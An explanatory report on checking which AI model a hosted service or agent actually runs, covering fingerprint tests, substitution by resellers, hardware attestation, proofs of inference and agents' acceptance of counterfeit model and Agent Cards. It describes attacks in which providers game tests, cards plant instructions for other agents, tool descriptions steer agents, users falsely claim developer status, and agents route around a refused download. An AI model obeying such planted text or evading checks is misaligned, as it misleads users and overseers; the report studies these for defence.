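Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and one false alarm in 28 tests wouldn't be surprising. The other five are harder to dismiss. On one platform, the model labeled Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the real one on 47.9% of questions, about as often as a different model would. On another, the model labeled Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the real one on 13.4%, which could mean partial substitution, a closely related model or changed settings.

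Prices are also consistent with substitution. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper offering on five of them and the more expensive offering on one. Opus was the most expensive of the six models in the table, so replacing it would save the most money. But Fang and colleagues say that other evidence is needed to establish the cause of these differences.

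### How long conversations mislead the tests

Most tests compare answers from new conversations, but in a long conversation, earlier messages affect how a model writes. Tian studied a reseller that begins a conversation with the genuine model and then switches to a cheaper one. The switch would be profitable because later requests cost more, since each request includes the whole conversation so far. In his eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the cost by 52–61%.

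The substitute also became harder to recognise because it imitated the style of the earlier replies. Software trained to recognise models by their writing caught DeepSeek posing as Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% of the time when it had taken over one of Sonnet's conversations. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

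Long conversations can also make a test reject the genuine model if the reference answers came from new conversations. A standard version of MET did this in 55–100% of repetitions for each of the nine models Tian tested. Long conversations changed one-word answers too. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma answered "3" 94% of the time in a new conversation and "7" 77% of the time in a long one.

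Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the conversation so far to the official API four times at each turn the tester wants to check. It then ranks these four reference replies and the service's reply by how much each resembles the claimed model's writing. If the service is running the genuine model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places.

The service's reply will come last 20% of the time by chance, so a single last place proves nothing. The chance of it coming last four times in a row is 1 in 625. Tian combines the ranks from several turns into one result, so the reply doesn't have to come last every time.

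After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine conversations. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. They have to be made at about the same time as the conversation. When Tian collected the official answers two to four days later, the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations.

### Testing a model inside a coding agent

In a coding agent, the software around the model, called a harness, gives it instructions, runs its tools and reports the results. The same model can therefore behave differently in different harnesses, and a fingerprint taken from a plain chat may not match its behavior in any of them.

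*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) looks at what agents do instead of what they say. Its method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One task shows whether the agent checks its work after changing a file, another shows how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third shows what it does when the written requirements contradict a test. The harness runs on the tester's own computer, so a provider can't falsify the record of which files changed or which tests ran.

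Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families with three harnesses: OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. They prepared separate references for each harness. When the model was known to be one of the 24, LIDAR identified it correctly in 91.4–98.9% of cases.

A reseller might use a model that the tester has never seen, so LIDAR was also tested on models for which it had no references. Its balanced accuracy in separating known from unknown models (the average of its success rates on the two groups) was about 80%. That is high enough to raise suspicion but too low to support an accusation, especially if the evidence is a single set of tasks.

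### Imitated fingerprints

A dishonest provider that knows about a test can try to pass it by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by training a cheaper model to give similar answers. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a provider could adjust a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

Many tests are easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple program to pick out questions about identity, random choices and other common test subjects. It recognised 98% of them while mistaking 1% of ordinary requests for tests. It recognised none of the KBF-style questions at first, and 40% after one example.

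Testers can make test questions harder to recognise by writing new ones for each test, keeping them private and mixing them with ordinary requests. KBF's questions are easy to replace and reword. LINEUP tests the replies in a conversation the customer would have had anyway, so it has no special questions to recognise.

Neither precaution gives certainty. A passed test shows only that the service behaved like the claimed model on those requests, within the test's margin of error. If a customer needs stronger evidence and the provider will cooperate, attestation can help.

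### Choosing a test

The right test depends on how much a false alarm would cost, what the customer can spend and what kind of provider is involved:

| Situation | Test to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of many services, where an alarm only leads to another check | One-word answers, at a few cents per model | Differences between honest hosts can look like substitution |
| A reseller of a commercial model, where a false accusation would be serious | KBF with new questions, on several days | Can miss a small share of substituted requests |
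| A host that has promised particular open weights and settings | MET, compared with a copy the customer runs | Rejects even small changes in settings |
| Long conversations | LINEUP | Needs the official API at the same time |
| A coding agent | LIDAR, with references for the same harness | Less reliable with unfamiliar models |

A large platform has to be careful about false alarms. If it checks 500 honest services with a test that wrongly rejects 7.3% of them, it will flag about 36. Repeating the test on those 36 would leave two or three flagged if the errors were random. It would clear far fewer services if the errors had a lasting cause, such as different software, because the same services would fail every time.

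Customers with a small budget can start by running 100 real tasks from their own work through both the service and the official API. This may reveal a loss of quality as large as the one on MedQA. It also measures performance on the work that matters most to them, though it could miss a substitute that is good at those tasks.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

An honest provider can fail every test described here. Before accusing one, the tester should rule out some common explanations:

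- **Compression.** Many hosts run compressed weights to save money, which can change the answers. The tester can ask which precision the host uses and compare the service with a copy compressed in the same way. A host that advertised full precision has still broken its promise.
- **A new version.** If the maker has updated the model since the tester collected the reference answers, the official API will fail the test too. The tester should therefore check the official API on the same day.
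- **Added instructions or different settings.** A business may tell the model to answer as a support assistant, or set how random its answers should be. Running the reference with the same instructions and settings should remove the difference.
- **Different serving software.** Two hosts can run the same weights and still produce slightly different answers. A comparison with several well-regarded hosts shows how much variation is normal.

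A model's published limits can change too. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) studied Ox Alpha, a model released anonymously on 20 August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It was listed with a limit of 1,048,576 tokens per conversation. Six days later, the Chinese company Z.ai revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, whose official limit was 1,310,720. Someone who compared only these limits might have concluded that Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3-Flash were different models.

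Xi had already linked Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 series on 23 August, partly by comparing the token counts each service reported for the same text. Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's, which fits a shared tokenizer plus a fixed hidden instruction. Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short texts, but not on long ones. An older model, GLM-5.2, matched at every length, so Xi needed Ox Alpha's published limits to tell the versions apart. This method is less useful against a dishonest reseller, who can alter the reported token counts.

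Xi also treats "cannot attribute" as a valid result when the evidence doesn't point to one model. A customer who suspects a reseller doesn't need to identify the model either. If the service keeps failing the test and the official API passes on the same day, the customer can ask for an explanation or switch providers.

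## Getting proof of identity from the provider

Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish accidental changes to a hosted model from deliberate deception. A good fingerprint test of the model's answers will eventually reveal a routine update, but it may miss a change that the provider has disguised. They suggest keeping some questions public, so that anyone can repeat the test, and others private. If only the answers to the private questions change, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones. When the provider has a reason to hide a change, they recommend proving the model's identity through attestation by the provider's hardware.

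OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" code, which varied too much to identify a model, is now marked as deprecated, and OpenAI's newer Responses API doesn't include it.

### Signed responses

A provider could sign each response together with the customer's request and the model's name. The signature would show who sent the text, but the model's name would still be only the provider's claim. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

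Signed responses would be more useful against resellers. If OpenAI signed its responses, a reseller that used a cheaper model couldn't produce OpenAI's signature for that model's output. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the response, or the reseller could reuse a signed answer to someone else's question. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) compares such signatures to software signatures and argues that they are enough for many purposes.

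### How hardware attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one that combines an isolated virtual machine on the main processor with a GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations. The hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. A customer could check such a system as follows:

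1. The customer's software sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
2. The processor signs a measurement, or digest, of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, along with the random number.
3. The GPU supplies its own signed report.
4. The customer's software checks that both signatures lead back to the manufacturers' keys.
5. It compares the measurement with the expected value for the approved server software.
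6. The server signs each response with a key named in the report, which ties the response to that machine.

The protection reduces output modestly. Song cites a test on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in which output fell by 2.9% when the machine handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

### Connecting the software to the weights

The server usually loads the weights after it starts, so the launch measurement may not cover them. A provider could run the approved software, load a cheaper model and still produce a valid report.

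*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that computes a digest of the weights it loads and adds the digest to the attestation report. The customer can trust this digest because the hardware has measured the code that computed it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes the digest once at startup and reuses it for every answer. *KNOX* (2026) also records digests of each input and output, which connects each answer to a specific prompt and set of weights.

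With all these parts in place, a provider has three obvious ways to cheat, and a different check catches each:

| What the provider does | Is the software measurement right? | Is the weights digest right? | Did the attested key sign the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads a cheaper model | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Alters the server to report a false digest | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the request to another machine | Yes | Yes | **No** |

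### Who the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the hardware makers to protect their signing keys and to build chips that don't leak secrets. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce false reports. Song adds that the method depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A correct measurement shows which program started, but not whether that program works as it should. If the approved server can send some requests to another model and sign the results, the report will still be valid. Someone therefore also has to read the code, build it and confirm that the build has the expected measurement.

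Anyone can compute the expected weights digest for an open model, but a closed model's customers have to trust the digest the maker publishes. If the maker publishes a cheaper model's digest under its best model's name, the cheaper model will pass every check. The digest can still show that the weights haven't changed since last month, or since an auditor tested them.

*Attestable Audit* proposes running a testing program inside protected hardware to measure a closed-weight model's performance and link the results to the digest. A customer could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the hosted weights are the ones that achieved a particular score.

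### Repeating the computation

A verifier with the weights can also check an answer by running the model again. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. The verifier compares its calculations with the provider's, allowing for small rounding differences between GPUs.

Song describes a method called TOPLOC, in which the provider sends 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. With *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier can instead use the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Song reports that DiFR scored above 0.999 out of 1 at distinguishing models compressed to four bits from the originals.

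The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. This method therefore suits an auditor with access to a closed model, or a customer checking a company that hosts an open one. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has helped develop CommitLLM, a protocol for auditing open models that is meant to be harder to fool than a fingerprint test and to require less computation than a full cryptographic proof.

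### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the model without having the weights or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running those weights on the prompt produced the answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that the provider still sees the prompt.

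These proofs used to be too slow for normal use. *DiFR* cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which they had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and the customer's computer takes about 17 seconds to check it.

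Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt reading, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Writing an answer takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead for a complete request could be lower.

A FlashProve proof may also cover less than a customer expects. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the proof checks only one token by default, though an optional setting checks the whole answer by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the model's random choices, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the proof for the shorter answer still passes. Solberg has developed a competing system, but Ticong also reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one token per request.

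FlashProve also needs a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, but services normally use floating-point numbers, which approximate decimals. The two versions chose different most likely tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match at every position less than 0.1% of the time, even at the lower rate. None of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number version completely. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or use the looser standard.

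Solberg's system, Sable, also uses whole numbers, but it checks every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg estimates that such a proof costs 6.4 cents. Sable is unsuitable for closed models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, works with ordinary floating-point models by checking random samples of the calculation. If a share s of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss the error with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. At s = 0.5, 20 samples would all miss it about once in a million attempts. But a dishonest provider could keep trying in private until the samples missed the error, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check.

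With that default, a provider could skip just under half the calculation and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 samples per check and costs about 6.6 times as much. Song has run the complete process only on a very small model, and suggests proving a random 1% of responses to save money. If a provider used a different model for 100 responses, the chance of checking at least one of them would be 63%.

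*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only part of the calculation, and has done so for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| System | Largest model tested | Reported proving cost | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times the GPU time for reading a prompt | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times the time to run its whole-number model | No |
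| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for the complete process | About 103 times the time to produce the answer | Designed to, but part of the security proof is unfinished |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of 163 blocks, in a single run | No |

Proofs with weaker guarantees can be much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces some cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how a model's internal values differ from those of other models. With this method, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the calculation, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove a calculation on Llama 2 7B.

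### Watermarked reasoning summaries

Some services show customers a summary of a model's reasoning. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed hiding a statistical mark in these summaries. Their method, SUMMARK, depends on an auditor whom both the provider and the customers trust:

1. The auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model.
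2. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model use its chosen tokens more often in summaries.
3. The provider runs the add-on but doesn't receive the key or the list of tokens.
4. The auditor counts the chosen tokens in a published summary and compares the result with the model's usual count.

Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 60 chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 40 would score (40 − 60) / 5 = −4, which is strong evidence that the claimed model didn't write it.

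Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of genuine summaries would fail. At that threshold, SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. For the hardest pair of models, it detected 87.4%. The main tests used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so performance on the largest commercial models is unknown.

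Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection in mathematics to 79%, and to 57.4% for the hardest pair. A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the marked summaries, and in the worst case the imitations passed 62.9% of the time. SUMMARK sometimes missed compression too, detecting it in only 3.6% of programming summaries when the smallest model ran at eight bits instead of 16.

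Even a perfect mark would identify only the model that wrote the summary, so a provider could have a cheap model write the answer and the genuine one write the summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out requires attestation or some other link between the answer and the summary.

### What providers want to keep secret

Providers have good reasons not to hand over their weights. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes weights as valuable intellectual property that is enormously expensive to create. Song lists other details a provider may want to protect, including the model's structure, number format, hidden instructions and private reasoning.

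A digest reveals none of these, but a badly designed proof system could, for example if the size of a proof depended on the number of layers. Song warns that even failing to produce a proof can reveal something about the model's internal values.

Providers may also want to keep private which version of a model handles each request. They often test updates on some customers first or use different versions in different countries. If every response included a digest, customers could discover these differences by comparing digests. A provider could reveal less by publishing a list of approved digests and proving only that each response came from a model on the list, but the customer then wouldn't know which version produced it.

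### What customers can check in late 2026

It is unclear how many commercial services offer attested inference. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that the key-management systems needed to offer it at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI.

Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*. The project's code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on protected hardware, but the stated purpose is to secure the company's weights and users' data. A service can have this protection without letting customers verify which model it runs.

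In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding to develop cryptographic proofs. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the company's system was limited to about 16,000 tokens and used whole numbers for some calculations. The company described its performance figures as alpha results.

A customer considering a service that advertises attested or confidential inference should ask:

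- Does the attestation report include a digest of the weights?
- Who publishes the expected digest, and can the customer compute it independently?
- Can outsiders read the server code and reproduce its measurement?
- Does a key named in the report sign every response?

Attestation is easiest to check for open models, because the customer can compute the weights digest from the maker's published files. If the host compresses the weights, it has to publish the compressed files or a reproducible way to make them.

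## Testing whether an agent accepts a false model identity

The checks described so far protect an agent only if it runs them and acts on the results. Suppose Mallory publishes an altered copy of Alice's translation model with a copied model card. An agent looking for Alice's model might install the copy, check it first or refuse it. No published experiment appears to have given agents counterfeit model cards or forged update notices and counted how many they accept, though one may exist.

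The closest evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which agents judged descriptions of other agents, chose between tools, or dealt with users who lied about who they were.

### What an Agent Card declares

Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 to give agents a common way to pass part of their work to another company's agent. Each agent's provider publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent to other agents, at a fixed path on its website. For example, an agent planning a trip might read the cards of three booking agents, choose one of the agents and send it the customer's dates, without a person reading any of the cards.

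Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, list the 14 fields in version 1.0 of the protocol:

| Fields | Required? |
|---|---|
| Name, description and skills | Yes |
| Version, connection details, supported features, input formats and output formats | Yes |
| Provider, documentation link and icon | No |
| Login methods and security requirements | No |
| Signatures | No |

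None of these card fields is for naming the model the agent runs on. A provider can name a model in the description, but it can also switch to a cheaper one without changing the card. Asking the agent which model it uses is also unreliable, as Pasquini and colleagues found with their decoy servers.

### How providers sign Agent Cards

A signed Agent Card works much like a signed model manifest. The main addition, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, is that the provider's and the receiver's software both first convert the card to a standard form. This form has fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so the same content always produces the same bytes.

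The signature can include the address of the public key, so Mallory could sign a false card and point to her own key. As with signed models, the receiver needs its own policy on which signers to accept.

According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's blog post, providers may sign their cards, and receivers should verify signatures when they are present. An attacker can get around this rule by deleting the signature, so a receiver should reject an unsigned card from a provider that normally signs them.

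Developers also have to turn these protections on. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and verification as separate options, so a provider could sign every card while none of its customers check the signatures. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports that signing is also optional in ACP, another agent protocol, and that it substantially reduces impersonation when enabled.

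Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed Agent Card, like a signed model card, may still contain false claims.

### Nine models judge real and altered cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for Agent Cards on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people labelled the cards independently and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other ten, they classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

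The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. It included a statement to other agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests, which is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The labels apply only to the text of the cards, because nobody tested whether the agents behaved as described in their cards.

The researchers then asked nine language models to classify the same cards. They also took 60 of the benign cards and altered each in ten ways, such as adding false skills or instructions to the reader. This produced 600 altered cards, which the models judged along with the 60 originals:

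| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Originals flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% |
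| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% |

Phi-4 flagged every untrusted real card, but it also flagged 131 benign ones, so more than four in five of its warnings were wrong. GPT-5.5 missed three untrusted cards and flagged only 14 benign ones, but about a third of its warnings were still wrong because most real cards are benign.

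Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 untrusted real cards but only a third of the altered ones. Stricter scoring explains part of the difference. An untrusted real card counted as caught if the judge called it either suspicious or malicious, but half of the altered cards counted only if the judge called them malicious. Even among the altered cards for which either label was enough, Mistral Nemo caught only 40%.

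False skills are the alteration most relevant to model identity. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the cards with false skills, and Mistral Nemo caught 13%. These judges could notice a claim that was exaggerated or didn't fit the rest of the card. They would have had much more trouble with a plausible lie, such as a claim that a translation agent also handles Finnish.

The judges' only task was to look for manipulation, and they had no tools. An agent booking a trip might read the card less carefully, or it might do better because it can look things up. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that they measured detection, not whether an attack would succeed against a working agent. They cite a separate experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which manipulated cards redirected agents to addresses an attacker controlled.

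### Choosing among nearly identical cards

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing acceptance in *A2ASecBench*. They asked an agent to choose between a genuine Agent Card and ten altered versions, each with one small difference, such as a look-alike letter in the name, a different web address or a higher version number. They ran 300 tests, 100 each in travel, healthcare and finance.

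On average, the five models tested missed the genuine card 82–83% of the time. Random choice among 11 cards would miss it 91% of the time, so the models did only a little better than guessing. In a separate series with fewer altered cards, the agents did no better than guessing:

| Altered cards | Genuine card missed | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
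| 7 | 95% | 88% |

These results don't show that agents prefer counterfeits. One version of the instructions told the agent to pick a card with the right skills and didn't mention authenticity. A card with a changed version number still had those skills, so the agent had no reason to avoid it.

The other version included a warning about counterfeits and an instruction to reject any card without a valid signature and an encrypted web address. But the template for the genuine cards had no signature and used an unencrypted address. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would have rejected every card, which presumably would have counted as a failure. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for the two versions.

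Another test used an agent whose card looked harmless but didn't match its behaviour. The other agents never detected the mismatch, and the system's score on ordinary finance tasks fell from 0.962 to 0.749. Inspecting the card couldn't have prevented this, because the problem was the agent's behaviour after it was chosen.

### How descriptions affect an agent's choice

Agents' choice of tools is easy to influence. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing and changed the description of one. A model could call either tool or both.

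When the description of one of two tools included an added sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective and should be used whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of tests and the other in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%.

Including a famous name in a tool's description had a weaker effect. When the description said that Google had developed the tool, GPT-4.1 used it in 66.7% of tests and the other tool in 46.5%. Qwen2.5-7B showed no preference. Across ten models, the usage rate was 55.1% for tools with a well-known name in the description and 39.4% for tools without one.

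These models are old by late 2026, and choosing a tool isn't the same as choosing a model. Still, the results suggest that a false claim about a model's maker could attract some agents even if those agents have no evidence for it.

Tool order also mattered. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. An experiment with model cards needs the same precaution, because a preference for the first card could otherwise look like trust in a counterfeit.

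Agents can also follow bad advice after they have chosen whom to consult. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice from an outside advisor significantly reduced agents' performance in three kinds of task. Models that did well without advice weren't significantly better at resisting malicious advice. The correlation was 0.28, but it apparently came from only 18 pairs of scores, so a modest link is still possible.

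None of these experiments varied the stated model name, so it remains unclear whether that name changes how another model judges or cooperates with the model using it. A simple test would give an agent the same answer several times, each time attributed to a different model, and check whether the agent rates or follows the answer differently.

### Models that test a user's identity

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, studied false claims about users rather than models. They told five models that the user had helped develop them. When a model replied that it couldn't confirm this, they asked it to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer. They answered the questions with detailed technical explanations based partly on public documents, then asked the model for a verdict.

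| Model | Response to the bare claim | Wrote a test? | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Yes | Cannot verify |
| Claude | Rejected | No | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Yes | Accepted as a developer |

Three of the five models accepted the claim, but Abbas and Xu report only one outcome for each model and don't say how often they repeated the experiment. The result therefore doesn't mean that models accept such claims 60% of the time.

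The false verdicts had limited consequences. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status gave no extra access. Llama claimed to see details of the system it was running on, and some of these conflicted with the actual setup. It still refused to reveal passwords and keys.

An agent could make the same mistake when trying to identify another model. It might ask a service some technical questions, find the answers convincing and conclude that the service runs the claimed model. Unlike a fingerprint test, this procedure doesn't compare the service with a trusted source, so it shows only that the service can give convincing answers.

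Abbas and Xu conclude that confirmation of identity has to come from outside the model. They recommend keeping a record that the model can't edit of who confirmed an identity and when the confirmation expires. Otherwise, an agent could write "verified" in its notes one day and treat it as fact the next.

### Designing a direct test

An experiment on false model identities could use a private copy of a model hub, with invented publishers and harmless models. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as installing a version of Alice's translation model that was built from an approved base model and can handle Finnish. The agent doesn't know the task is a test, and it can refuse the model or ask a person for help.

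The tester varies three things:

- The model card is genuine, copied from Alice's and attached to other weights, false about the base model, or false about what the model can do.
- The signature is absent, valid but from the wrong signer, or valid and from Alice.
- The agent has a tool for checking signatures, or it doesn't.

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. In the combinations without the tool, the agent also shouldn't have a command line where it could run the same check.

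A valid signature from Alice doesn't make every card true, so the tester has to decide in advance what the agent could find out:

| Card with Alice's signature | What the signature shows | What would expose a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Alice published these files | There is nothing to expose |
| Copied and attached to other weights | Alice signed the card, but not these weights | The list of files that the signature covers |
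| False base model | Alice signed a false claim about lineage | Comparing the weights with the claimed base model's |
| False capability | Alice signed a false claim about performance | Testing the model on Finnish |

The last two cards are false but pass a signature check, so they test whether the agent mistakes a valid signature for proof of everything on the card. The best response is to say that Alice published the model but the claim remains unconfirmed, or to run another test if one is available.

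The tester should count what the agent does, not what it says. An agent that calls a model suspicious and then installs it has accepted it. Three results matter:

1. **Acceptance.** The share of false cards after which the agent loads the model or sends it work.
2. **Attempts to verify.** Whether the agent uses the tool before installing, where it gets the expected signer's name, and whether it obeys the result. A check that takes the name from Mallory's card is worthless.
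3. **Rejection of genuine models.** The share of Alice's real releases that the agent refuses.

The third result is needed because an agent that rejects every model never accepts a counterfeit, and would otherwise appear to succeed. The tester should report genuine models separately if they are unsigned or signed by someone other than their developer, such as NVIDIA's signed copy of Llama. Refusing one may be correct under a strict policy, but it also rules out a usable model.

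Some tests should offer the agent one model, and others a choice of several in random order. Repeating some tests with well-known publishers' names would show whether the agent is less careful when it recognizes the publisher. These tests need the private hub because a realistic fake with a famous name could mislead real users if it were public.

### How many trials to run

An agent that accepts each counterfeit with probability p has a (1 − p)⁶⁰ chance of accepting none in 60 independent trials. An agent that accepts 5% of counterfeits would therefore still get a perfect score about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

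The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which a perfect score has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials with no acceptances | Upper limit on the true acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer when there are many trials. One acceptance in 60 trials would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

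A 5% success rate per attempt may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Running 60 trials of each of the 24 combinations would take 1,440 runs for one agent. A tester who can't do that many should focus on the most likely attacks, such as an unsigned copy, and run more trials of each. Combining results from different attacks can hide a weakness. If an agent rejects 50 unsigned copies and accepts all ten models with a false base, its overall acceptance rate is 17%, even though it caught none of the false claims about the base.

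The trials also have to be independent. Every run should start with an agent that has no memory of the other runs, and the tasks, publishers and wording should vary. Sixty runs of one prompt show how the agent responds to that prompt, but it might respond differently if the model card were slightly longer or the request more urgent.

### Instructing the agent or enforcing the check

A developer can tell an agent to verify every model before installing it, or have a separate program do the verification. The program could work as follows:

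1. The agent asks for a model by publisher and name.
2. The program looks up the expected signer in a policy that the agent can't edit.
3. It downloads the files, checks the signature and confirms that the signature covers everything the model needs.
4. If the check passes, it copies the files to storage that the agent can read but not change. Otherwise, it refuses and alerts a person.

The same approach works for Agent Cards. AG2 lets developers add a check that runs before the first request to another agent.

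The separate program is much more dependable than an agent for anything the program can check. An agent may forget an instruction, accept an excuse in a forged notice or take the expected signer's name from the wrong place. If the agent runs on a backdoored model, hidden instructions may make it skip the check. None of these failures changes what the program does.

| Problem | Agent told to verify | Separate program verifies |
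|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets to check | The counterfeit gets through | The program checks anyway |
| The fake card names Mallory as the expected signer | The agent may believe it | The program uses its own policy |
| Alice signed a false claim about the base model | The agent may investigate, if it has the tools | The claim gets through unless the program also compares weights |
| The agent can download models another way | The agent may still obey the instruction | The agent can bypass the program |

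There is little evidence on how much each approach helps. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack. Only 278 of these links (42%) had been tested directly, and strong protection was uncommon.

The experiment could compare the two approaches by repeating the same tasks with no instruction, with an instruction to verify, and with the separate program. In the runs with the program, the tester should count attempted and completed installations separately. If an agent tries to install 20 counterfeits and the program stops all 20, the system is safe against those attacks, but the agent would be unsafe without the program.

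The tester should also record what the agent does after a refusal. It may report the problem, or it may look for another copy and try to install that. A helpful agent has a reason to keep looking because its user asked for a working model, so the developer has to block direct downloads, including any the agent could start from a command line.
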